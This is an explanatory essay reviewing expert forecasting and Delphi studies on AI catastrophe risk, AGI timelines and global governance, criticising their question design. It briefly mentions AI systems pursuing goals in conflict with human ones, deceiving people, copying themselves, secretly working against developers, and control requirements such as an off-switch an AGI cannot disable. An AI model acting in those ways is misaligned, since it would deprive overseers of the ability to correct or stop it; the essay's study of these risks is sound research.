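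The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, but its summary of the wave leaves out the answers, including where regulation ranked. Even a high rank would show only that panelists expected regulation to delay AGI, not whether they thought the delay would make AGI safer or just postpone the same dangers.

### The slow and rapid scenarios, and the dispute over them

The institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030 to ask about the pace of progress. They describe what AI can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses it.

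In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and it can write decent short stories. Robots in some homes can make coffee or load a dishwasher, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The moderate scenario lies between them.

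Critics objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. No scenario described a stall, which left out anyone who expected AI to stall in 2025, and the label "slow" might persuade people that such advances were the minimum to expect. A member of the institute's team replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so a stall would count as slow, and that some panelists had complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The disagreement suggests that panelists had different views of what AI could already do.

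A second objection concerned the wording of the question. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. But the institute had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, and a forecast share of votes is different from a probability. An expert who answered 25% could be certain that a quarter of the panel will vote for "rapid", or could see a one-in-four chance that everyone will and a three-in-four chance that nobody will.

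The two figures can differ even for a careful forecaster. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 15% to vote for it mistakenly if it doesn't. The panelist should then expect rapid progress to get 22.5% of the votes, more than twice the probability they gave it.

The institute accepted the criticism and by December 2025 had changed the text to describe the average expert's view as a forecast that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended the indirect question because it can score a forecast only against an outcome it can check, and people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The correction makes the report accurate, but it is still unclear what panelists meant, because some of them probably read the question as a request for a probability. The 23% is therefore weak evidence of how likely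 experts think rapid progress is. The problem matters less for Wave 9, in which the institute asked for forecasts of what would follow if progress were slow or rapid.

### The risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that a catastrophe linked to AI would, within five years, kill more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's world population, that means more than 800 million deaths. The table gives the median expert's forecasts and the ratios and differences calculated from them.

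| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 percentage points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 percentage points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 percentage points |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which fits the two later dates. The ratio for 2030 is much higher, but it depends on a forecast of less than one in a thousand, and people are poor at estimating such small chances. The fivefold ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the forecasts, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If the median forecast for 2100 under slow progress had been 3% instead of 2%, the ratio would have been about three.

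A ratio of medians also doesn't show how much the typical panelist thinks pace matters. In a panel of three, one member might put the risk at 1% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, another at 2% and 4%, and the third at 20% in both cases. The median forecast would rise fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the median of the members' individual increases would be only twofold.

The institute avoided this problem when it compared AI with other dangers by calculating AI's share of the total risk for each panelist before taking the median. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress. Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it would play some part in almost any catastrophe. Others thought that dangers unrelated to AI would remain substantial whatever happened.

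The pace of AI progress made less difference to forecasts of less extreme harms. The median expert expected the FBI to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which is about 50% more. Even with slow progress, losses would more than double from the nearly $21 billion reported in 2025, so much of the expected growth does not depend on how fast AI advances.

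Panelists also forecast some harms without assuming a particular pace of AI progress. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. But the public was also less likely than experts to expect benefits. In Wave 8, 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Many experts apparently expect both such an event and a positive effect overall.

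### Why the ratios do not show what slowing AI would achieve

In the table, the risk of catastrophe is four-fifths lower under slow progress than under rapid progress, but the two kinds of world that panelists compared may differ in more than the speed of AI. The forecasts therefore don't show that slowing AI would cut the risk by that much. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts, since people who ask for them usually want to know what causes what.

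The panel's figures for 2100 are consistent with the speed of AI progress having no effect on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that today's methods can produce extremely powerful AI. If they can, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 11% at any speed, and there is a 90% chance that progress up to 2030 is rapid. If they can't, the risk is 1% at any speed, and there is a 90% chance that progress is slow. The risk is then 10% when progress is rapid (90% of 11%, plus 10% of 1%) and 2% when it is slow (10% of 11%, plus 90% of 1%). These are exactly the median expert's forecasts, but in this example a law that slowed AI would not reduce the risk.

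In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They evidently believed that speed itself has some effect, but the forecasts don't separate that effect from what rapid progress would reveal about the technology.

Their forecasts about AGI are ambiguous in the same way. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive this century, with most of that probability falling long after 2030. Many worlds with slow progress up to 2030 should therefore still get AGI before 2100, yet the median expert put the risk of catastrophe in slow worlds at only 2%. Panelists may believe that a few extra decades would make AGI much safer, which would be a reason to slow AI down. They may also believe that slow progress this decade would be a sign that AGI will not come this century,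 or will be weaker when it does, but that would not be a reason to slow it down.

The scenarios also do not specify why progress is slow, and the risk could depend on whether companies ran out of money or governments agreed on limits. A deliberate slowdown might only reduce progress from rapid to moderate, and the institute's summary gives no catastrophe forecasts for moderate progress.

The Wave 9 summary contains no matching forecasts for alignment, control or regulation. For example, the institute could have asked panelists to assume rapid progress and compare outcomes with and without a requirement that governments approve each new frontier model, or with and without a reliable method of aligning AI systems. Because only the pace of progress varies between the forecasts, the fivefold ratio can't show that pace matters more than the other factors.

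Regulation affects the forecasts indirectly. Some panelists doubted that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the world's population because they expected smaller disasters to bring protective rules first. Their low estimates depend partly on governments responding in time, and that assumption would fail if policymakers took the estimates as a reason to do nothing.

### When a government will restrict a model

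The institute did ask how soon regulation might come. The median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Forecasters who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the earliest restriction would likely come through the powers in Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date thought that companies' voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary. They also argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of blocking its release.

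On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, suspended for all foreign nationals. The export-control order did not count as a qualifying case because Anthropic had already released both models. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch for a case that did qualify, including any government action over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

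The episode shows how narrow the question was. A government can cut off most of a model's potential users without restricting its initial release, so the median date of 2030 is not a forecast of when binding intervention will begin. The forecast also doesn't measure how much a restriction would improve safety, which would require estimates of the risk of catastrophe with and without one.

### The benefits of rapid progress

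Slowing AI could also have costs, which the institute explored in Wave 10, from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives these median expert forecasts:

| Outcome | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
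| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Experts also expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. They expected developing economies to gain much less. Some panelists thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer countries of their usual route out of poverty. Many doubted that AI would do much about the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high even where treatments exist. Forecasts of global life satisfaction hardly changed with the pace of AI progress.

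By a rough calculation, the risks and benefits in these forecasts may be of similar size. If rapid progress prevented 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases for fifty years, it would save nearly 58 million lives. If it also raised the chance of a catastrophe by eight percentage points, and the catastrophe killed a tenth of 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 64 million lives. Both figures are probably too low, since AI could prevent deaths from many other causes and a catastrophe could kill far more than a tenth of humanity. Someone who cares about future generations would give much more weight to any chance of extinction. As with the risks, AI may not cause all of the difference in benefits between the scenarios, because a world with rapid AI progress may be richer or better governed for other reasons. Slowing AI would therefore not necessarily give up all of those benefits.

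### The study of economists

The institute's researchers examined the economic questions more closely in a companion study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). They asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely different rates of AI progress were and what the economy would look like under each. This let them separate two reasons why experts disagree. Two economists who both expect rapid AI progress to raise growth to 8% may still give different overall forecasts, because one thinks rapid progress is likely and the other doesn't. Or they may agree on how likely rapid progress is, but one expects it to bring growth of 8% and the other 3%.

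Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would progress. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would therefore leave much of their disagreement unresolved. The result may not hold for catastrophic risk, where experts could disagree for different reasons.

The study also found that experts strongly favoured targeted policies such as retraining workers, while the public supported both these and broader ones, including a job guarantee and a universal basic income. These policies would help people cope with the economic effects of AI, but would not change how companies build AI systems or when they release them.

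## The Millennium Project's study of how to govern artificial general intelligence

In 2023 the Millennium Project, which has more than 70 local groups around the world, began studying which rules would make AGI safer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress, but not about such rules. In three phases, a team led by the Millennium Project's chief executive, Jerome Glenn, collected the views of 55 AI leaders, ran a large Delphi survey on possible rules, and produced five scenarios reaching to 2035. The Millennium Project's *Future AI – AGI* (2026), released in August, brings the phases together, although the opinions in it date from 2023.

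Glenn's team defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously, and that solves novel and complex problems at least as well as people do. The definition includes no test of cost or employment, but it requires the ability to edit code, which the definitions used by AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute do not. The team defined artificial superintelligence as AGI that has become independent of humans and pursues purposes of its own. Most researchers use the term for any AI far more capable than the best human experts, but the Project's definition excludes such a system if it still obeys humans.

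### Phase 1: the views of 55 AI leaders

A steering committee wrote 22 questions and chose 55 experts and "thought leaders", mostly from the United States, China, Russia, Canada, Britain and the European Union. According to The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), some gave interviews, some wrote answers, and the team took the views of others from their online statements. Sam Altman of OpenAI's views, for example, came from YouTube and his company's blog. Glenn's slides for a planning meeting (The Millennium Project, 2023) put the number of interviews at about 25, so the press release for the 2026 report (The Millennium Project, 2026) overstates the number when it refers to interviews with 55 thinkers.

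Participants answered only the questions they chose. About thirty experts answered the question about the path to AGI, but only seven answered the one about the powers needed to enforce a UN convention. ChatGPT also supplied two answers, though the team did not count it among the 55 participants.

The team did not ask for probabilities, so the answers about timing give no median. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was possible in a few years, maybe within a decade. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had recently cut his estimate from 20 to 50 years to 20 or less, and would not rule out five. Stuart Russell expected that finding the missing ideas would take at least a decade, and applying them at scale perhaps another. An anonymous retired OECD specialist in existential risk gave one to five years. Glenn's team concluded that AGI could arrive in less than ten years, which even someone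 who expects it in thirty could accept as a possibility.

The experts disagreed about what the alignment problem is. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, considered alignment solved in theory, because a chatbot asked what an ethical person would do almost always gets it right. This supports his view only if the system also acts on its answers. He thought the hard part is that companies and governments direct AI towards their own ends. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that a superintelligence will know what people want, but wrote that "the entire difficulty is getting a superintelligence to care". He had worked on alignment for ten years, given up, and concluded that development should stop.

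Russell thought perfect alignment was neither feasible nor necessary. In his approach, the system stays uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask before doing anything harmful and to let them switch it off. Control then comes from how its designers set up its goals.

Other proposals for control relied on hardware. Russell also wanted chips that run only code certified as safe, and Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute favoured a limit on computing operations, because auditors can measure them. Such measures work best if AGI requires enormous computing power. The OECD specialist pointed out that regulators would then need to watch only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chipmakers. If better algorithms could produce AGI from models no larger than GPT-4, regulators would have to police a very large number of developers.

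The same specialist thought enforcement might ultimately require the right to invade a country that was building a dangerous system. Goertzel agreed that controlling AGI worldwide would take extreme force, which he compared to Orwell's *1984*, and opposed it for that reason. The two disagreed about how likely extinction is and what people should sacrifice to avoid it.

Several experts wanted an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat saw some promise in the idea but said AI is harder to oversee, because nuclear programmes need rare materials and special equipment, whereas researchers share AI methods openly and many people can get the hardware. He added that atomic bombs already existed when governments founded the agency, while nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio was encouraged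 that rivals had signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science thought serious global cooperation was impossible, and David Kelley of the AGI Lab wanted no regulation of AI at all.

The questionnaire had no separate question about the pace of development, but some experts raised it. Tallinn supported a six-month pause in work on models beyond GPT-4, partly to find out whether companies would cooperate. Bill Gates objected that if only responsible developers paused, the others would benefit. Altman preferred a gradual transition in which companies release weaker systems first and learn from them.

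### The argument from initial conditions

One question asked which initial conditions would prevent a harmful superintelligence from emerging later. Behind it lies the central assumption of the study. In The Millennium Project's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn argues that the initial conditions of AGI will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity. Put together from the Project's reports, the argument has five steps:

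1. An AGI can rewrite its own code, so what it becomes depends on how it starts.
2. Without regulation, governments and companies would release many AGIs that rewrite themselves and interact, and superintelligences would emerge from them.
3. People could not control these superintelligences.
4. People can therefore influence them only in advance, through the way they design, license and use AGI.
5. International rules take years to agree and enforce, so governments should start before AGI exists.

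This makes governance urgent even for someone who does not expect AGI soon. If a treaty took 13 years to negotiate and put into force, governments that began today would finish in 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts imply about a 20% chance that AGI, as the institute defines it, will arrive by then. But the urgency comes from uncertainty about the date. If everyone knew that AGI was fifty years away, governments could wait and write better-informed rules.

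Several of the 55 gave reasons to doubt the earlier steps. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram said that initial conditions are not enough to predict a model's behavior with certainty, and expected many AI systems to keep one another in balance. Goertzel put more weight on experience, suggesting that AIs that spend their early years teaching children may turn out better than AIs that spend them spying and killing. Gabriel Mukobi, a doctoral student at Stanford, warned against fixing values permanently, since past societies would have locked in denying women the vote. If these critics are right, the ability to correct AGI later matters at least as much as a good start. Glenn's team partly addressed this by proposing continuous audits and updates, which would work as long as an AGI remained correctable.

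Even if the initial conditions determine everything, governance may not determine the initial conditions. They include an AGI's goals and training data, which depend on technical knowledge. If nobody knows how to give an AGI safe goals, a treaty requiring them can only stop development. If a cheap and reliable method exists, most companies might use it without a treaty, though Glenn would reply that somebody must still enforce it on the rest. The argument about initial conditions therefore supports early work on alignment as strongly as early work on rules.

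### Phase 2: 41 possible requirements

The Millennium Project ran a Real-Time Delphi, a Delphi survey without rounds, from 15 November to 31 December 2023. Its later summaries report 335 participants from 65 countries. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people signed in and 229 answered at least one question, so about a third of the participants counted answered no questions.

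Participants scored 41 possible requirements on a scale up to 10, and Glenn's team reported the percentage who gave each a 9 or 10. The table groups the highest- and lowest-rated requirements by who would have to act, largely following the Project's summary.

| Who would act | Highest rated | Lowest rated |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Ensure that an AGI cannot disable its off-switch or prevent human intervention (75%) | Give it a capacity for self-reflection and compassion (29%); build in software that lets regulators audit it continuously (29%) |
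| Governments | Require strong security, secure infrastructure and vetting of staff (59%) | Make users keep a log of the AGI's use, like a flight recorder (33%) |
| United Nations | Address and deter AGI arms races (66%) | Learn from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties (28%) |
| Users | Keep unauthorised people and machines from operating or changing an AGI (73%) | Keep the log (33%) |

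The requirements can also be sorted by the factor they concern:

| Factor | Examples, with the share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| Control | Protected off-switch (75%); human and automatic shutdown when an AGI breaks the rules (70%); a built-in pause after unexpected actions (55%); human supervision of self-improvement (41%) |
| Alignment | Respect for Asimov's three laws of robotics (60%); proof of alignment with agreed international principles (50%); audits of training material for bias and shared values (49%); compassion (29%) |
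| Regulation | Compliance with a UN convention (57%); proof of safety before licensing (57%); unannounced inspections (47%); national liability laws (40%); national licensing (39%); power to cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders (38%) |

Nine requirements scored 65% or more. Five of them concern control and none concerns alignment. The others include a ban on subliminal manipulation (68%) and a rule that an AGI must always identify itself as AI (74%).

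The scores do not establish that the panel thought control mattered most, because the items were not equivalent. Many control items describe a result that almost everyone wants, such as an off-switch that works, while many regulatory items describe mechanisms with obvious burdens, such as licences and logs. If the Project had asked about "a licensing system that reliably keeps dangerous AGI off the market", it might have scored as well as the off-switch. The alignment items were also weak. One participant noted that Asimov had invented his laws as a plot device and repeatedly shown them to fail. Another doubted that anyone could say what would count as proof of alignment, since people cannot prove it of each other.

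The scores also mix importance with feasibility. One respondent gave a 7 to putting UN software inside every AGI because they doubted it was realistic. Another gave a 10 to monitoring early signs of superintelligence because they hoped a high score would get people talking about it. In a policy Delphi, respondents would have rated importance and feasibility separately.

Participants raised objections in their comments that the percentages don't show. Switching off an AGI that runs a hospital could kill people, and an attacker might trigger the switch. Logs could violate users' privacy, and nobody could realistically audit training sets of trillions of words or word fragments. A larger problem is that the questions covered only non-military AGI. One participant expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research, in which case none of the licensing rules would apply to it.

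### Five models of global governance

Participants then judged how effective five arrangements would be. Between 179 and 190 people rated each one.

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, assisted by narrow AI systems that check compliance | 51% | 19% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with the UN's telecommunications and development bodies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 25% |
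| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns, developed by many organisations | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a limited number of internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 36% |
| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 26% |

The top and bottom models are ten percentage points apart, and another panel could easily have ranked them differently. The difference in opposition is clearer, as the chip centres had nearly twice as many sceptics as the mixed body, which ranked first. Some thought it was too late to collect the hardware, and others feared that the centres would attract hackers or that countries outside the treaty would build unregulated AGI.

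Almost as many participants expected decentralised AGI to work as expected a UN agency to, which fits poorly with the Project's summary that most participants wanted both national and global governance. The ratings cannot explain this mismatch, because participants did not have to choose between models. The list of models also omitted a verified deal between the United States and China alone, although the OECD specialist had suggested in Phase 1 that effective rules might begin with those two countries.

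### Phase 3: five scenarios to 2035

Goertzel and Glenn wrote the scenarios with three other futurists: Mariana Todorova, Bulgaria's AI representative to UNESCO; David Wood, who founded London Futurists; and José Cordeiro, who chairs the Project's group in Venezuela. The scenarios range "from failure to success", according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Glenn's 2023 slides describe the aim of this phase as testing several governance models in detailed scenarios.

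Because the scenarios are designed to test governance models, they differ mainly in their institutions. Technical progress and technical safety can still determine individual events, but success in the stories will tend to result from governance and failure from its absence.

Not all the authors shared Glenn's confidence in institutions. In Phase 1, Goertzel said that what AGIs do and who owns them will matter more than regulation, and predicted that countries would sign treaties to slow AGI and then break them. *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope* (Wood, 2024) presents four other scenarios of the transition. Wood hopes that all but one will prove "self-blocking prophecies", warnings that stop themselves from coming true. Readers should not treat a scenario written for that purpose as the writer's forecast.

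### Who took part and who paid

The Millennium Project recruited the panel for its *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023) through its local groups and contacts, and by an open invitation to everyone studying or working on the future governance of AGI. People who think AGI is a fantasy, or that global rules are pointless, had little reason to accept. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men, and only 3% of participants came from Africa. The listed participants include AI researchers, diplomats, consultants and two science fiction authors, as well as Glenn and the Project's co-founder Theodore Gordon, who were both on the team running the study.

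Other roles overlapped too. Glenn, Todorova, Wood and Cordeiro had served on the Phase 1 team before they wrote scenarios. Goertzel was one of the 55 experts, and the Delphi questionnaire named his company's network as an example of the decentralised model. Such overlaps are common in a small field, but agreement between the phases is weak confirmation because they involved largely the same people.

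The Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for Phase 1. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and two people associated with it, Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, are among the 55 experts. Both used their entries to argue for a pause. The funders do not appear to have suppressed opposing views, since the report prints Kelley's and Goertzel's attacks on regulation at length. The funders' interest is more likely to have affected which study they funded than what the experts said in it.

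The wording of the questions is a more serious limit. The Millennium Project's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI*, a press release from August 2023, called for a UN convention and a UN AGI agency. Three months later, the Delphi's first question was what design concepts a UN AGI agency should include. Participants who thought such an agency was a mistake could say so in a comment or give low scores, but they could not choose to spend the same effort on alignment research or on slowing development instead.

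The study contains no conditional forecasts comparing, for example, a strong UN agency with a reliable method of alignment, so it cannot show that governance matters more than other factors. It does list possible rules in unusual detail, along with the objections lawmakers would face if they tried to adopt them.

### From the study to the United Nations

Glenn's team meant the study to influence governments. In a June 2024 briefing sheet, The Millennium Project argued that the EU's AI Act, the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI and the 28-government Bletchley Declaration all dealt with narrow AI. This is true only if generative AI counts as narrow, as the Project holds. The Project asked for draft legislation to authorise national licensing of AGI, and wanted the US standards institute NIST to prepare simulations for testing a system's safety before it is licensed.

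The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of the Assembly's former presidents, then asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. Its other members were Bengio, Russell, Tallinn, Todorova, Lan Xue of China, José Villalobos of Costa Rica, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea and Renan Araujo of Brazil, all serving in a personal capacity. Five of the nine, including Glenn, had already contributed to the Project's study, so the panel was not an independent check on the study's conclusions.

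In its 2025 report, the panel recommended a global observatory to give early warning of advances towards AGI, an international system for certifying that AGI is secure and trustworthy, a UN framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency. It also called for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI. Most of these proposals closely follow the Delphi results. For example, 59% of participants had rated monitoring for early signs of superintelligence 9 or 10, and 57% had given the same rating to compliance with a UN convention.

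In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments had agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, before Glenn's panel reported, so its report did not prompt that decision. Both bodies deal with non-military AI in general, and neither can license or inspect an AGI. In January 2026, *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance* (Glenn, 2026) still urged governments to start negotiating.

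## Two Delphi studies on reducing AI risk and making rules work

The Millennium Project asked participants which rules for AGI mattered, but not how much the rules would reduce the danger or whether governments were likely to adopt them. Two other Delphi studies addressed these questions more directly. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, with and without extra efforts to prevent one. In 2024, researchers in Finland asked 29 European experts which AI policies they wanted and which they expected to get.

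Neither group of researchers asked when AGI will arrive. The MIT forecasts stop at 2030, so they leave out any later danger from AGI. The European experts rated policies but did not estimate how much harm they would prevent.

### The 24 risks and the definition of a catastrophe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the MIT study, takes its list of risks from a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 kinds. They include toxic content, fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment and environmental damage. Three of them correspond roughly to alignment, regulation and pace:

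- AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values.
- Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI.
- Competitive dynamics, meaning a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

None of the risks closely matches control. The nearest, loss of human agency, is mainly about people handing their decisions to AI, not about whether they could still shut it down.

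Experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 155 claimed expertise in governance failure, 125 in AI with conflicting goals, 68 in competitive dynamics and 34 in environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. Two more rounds followed, and about four-fifths of the experts completed all three rounds.

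A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm in another area, such as the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to judge a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the most serious one.

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. One panelist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, that would count as a catastrophe even in a future that was good overall. The scale also doesn't specify whether the losses must come from a single event. Some panelists evidently added up losses over the five years, because they wrote of a $20 billion annual threshold and thought AI-assisted fraud had already passed it.

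A 20% chance of catastrophe in this study may therefore refer to anything from years of growing fraud to a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. This helps explain why the figures are much higher than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1% or less.

### How much risk the experts expected mitigation to remove

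The table shows the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 for five of the risks, under business as usual and with pragmatic efforts by organisations and governments. The reductions are calculated from these averages.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts | Reduction in percentage points | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
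| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| Governance failure | 14% | between 5% and 10% | 4 to 9 | 29% to 64% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to attack others. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems' abilities, such as deceiving people, finding security flaws or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned goals or an accident.

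Of the 18 risks that reached 10% under business as usual, five stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

The rows of the table overlap, so adding them would count some disasters several times. Suppose a company racing its competitors releases a model without proper tests, no law requires the tests, and criminals use the model to shut down a continent's power grid. That disaster could count as competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and a cyberattack. One panelist gave governance failure a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe because it causes races and unsafe releases. Because of this overlap, the higher figure for conflicting goals (17%) than for governance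 failure (14%) is not evidence that alignment matters more than regulation.

In percentage points, the highest risks fell the most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, that work on them may already be under way, or that a high figure may have further to fall. The proportional cuts suggest that the last reason explains much of the pattern. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the risk from false information fell from 12.8% to 7%, a cut of 45%, almost the same as for dangerous capabilities. The proportional cut was larger for competitive dynamics and smaller for environmental harm, which fell from 17% to 12%.

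The cuts should be treated with caution because they are so similar for such different problems. The same people answered both questions, and telling them to assume that governments are making an effort encourages lower answers. One panelist noticed that answers tended to drop by about five points and asked how much of this was a bias towards round numbers. The average severity of harm, on a scale of 1 to 5, also fell by a similar 0.36 to 0.53 points for every risk, although the measures that reduce toxic content have little in common with those that reduce carbon emissions.

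The experts may also have had different sets of policies in mind, as Saeri and colleagues concede. They kept the description of mitigation efforts short because they feared that details, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers. One panelist who expected mitigation to reduce the risk from misaligned AI mentioned methods for detecting systems that secretly work against their developers, but attributed much of the reduction to slower AI progress and to rules that force companies to adopt basic internal security. Because a single answer could combine control, pace and regulation, the eight-point drop for AI with conflicting goals is not an estimate of what alignment research would achieve. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study in which experts would rate individual measures for effectiveness and feasibility.

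### Safeguards when companies are racing

A company that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit and its competitors may gain customers. Companies may therefore not use a technical safeguard even if it works well. Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers is not enough, and that regulation, legal liability or compulsory insurance is needed to make companies pay for the risks they impose on others.

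Suppose, for example, that five companies contribute equally to a risk, and a new safeguard removes 90% of the risk from any model that has it. If one company adopts the safeguard, the total risk falls by 18%. If a law makes all five adopt it, the total risk falls by 90%. The safeguard is equally effective in both cases, so the larger reduction comes from the law.

Competitive dynamics, the risk that comes from racing itself, had the largest proportional reduction in the table, perhaps because the experts' estimates rest on the assumption that companies and governments make an effort. If they all do, the race has already eased and much of the problem is solved. The experts' 7% is an estimate of the danger that would remain, not of how likely racing companies are to make the effort.

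Some panelists thought AI developers might cooperate on safety. One proposed that developers set up a jointly owned insurance company, through which they would set minimum standards and police one another. Every developer has a reason to avoid an accident that turns the public and regulators against the whole industry, as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. The same panelist was less confident about races between countries, where no government can impose rules on the others.

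Other risks would persist even if every company adopted the best safeguards. An AI system that follows its owner's instructions can still put people out of work or make its owner very powerful. Saeri and colleagues think these problems require competition policy and protection for workers, which a developer's safety team cannot provide.

### Who is responsible and who is vulnerable

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it, on a scale of 1 to 5. For nearly every risk, the median vulnerability of AI users and of other people affected by AI was 4 or 5. For responsibility, developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations, received 4 or 5, while the affected public mostly received 2 or 3.

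The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* compares this with aviation and nuclear power, where the public is also exposed to dangers that only others can prevent. In those industries, mandatory standards, inspections and liability give the responsible parties a reason to be careful. The initiative infers that AI needs rules and a system to enforce them. The inference is reasonable, but the experts did not rate whether regulation would work, so it is the researchers' argument, not a survey finding.

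The responsibility scores are hard to interpret because they combine who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm. One panelist rated governance bodies "minimally responsible" for fraud, reasoning that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try. Someone could hold that view and still believe that only governments can stop the fraud.

The gap between responsibility and vulnerability also narrows for the worst disasters. A catastrophe that killed millions of people might well kill employees of AI companies, and one panelist wrote that the recklessness of rival developers threatens all of them. Companies would still have an incentive to race, because the winner could keep most of the profit but would suffer only a small part of any harm.

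### Can averaged guesses about rare disasters be trusted?

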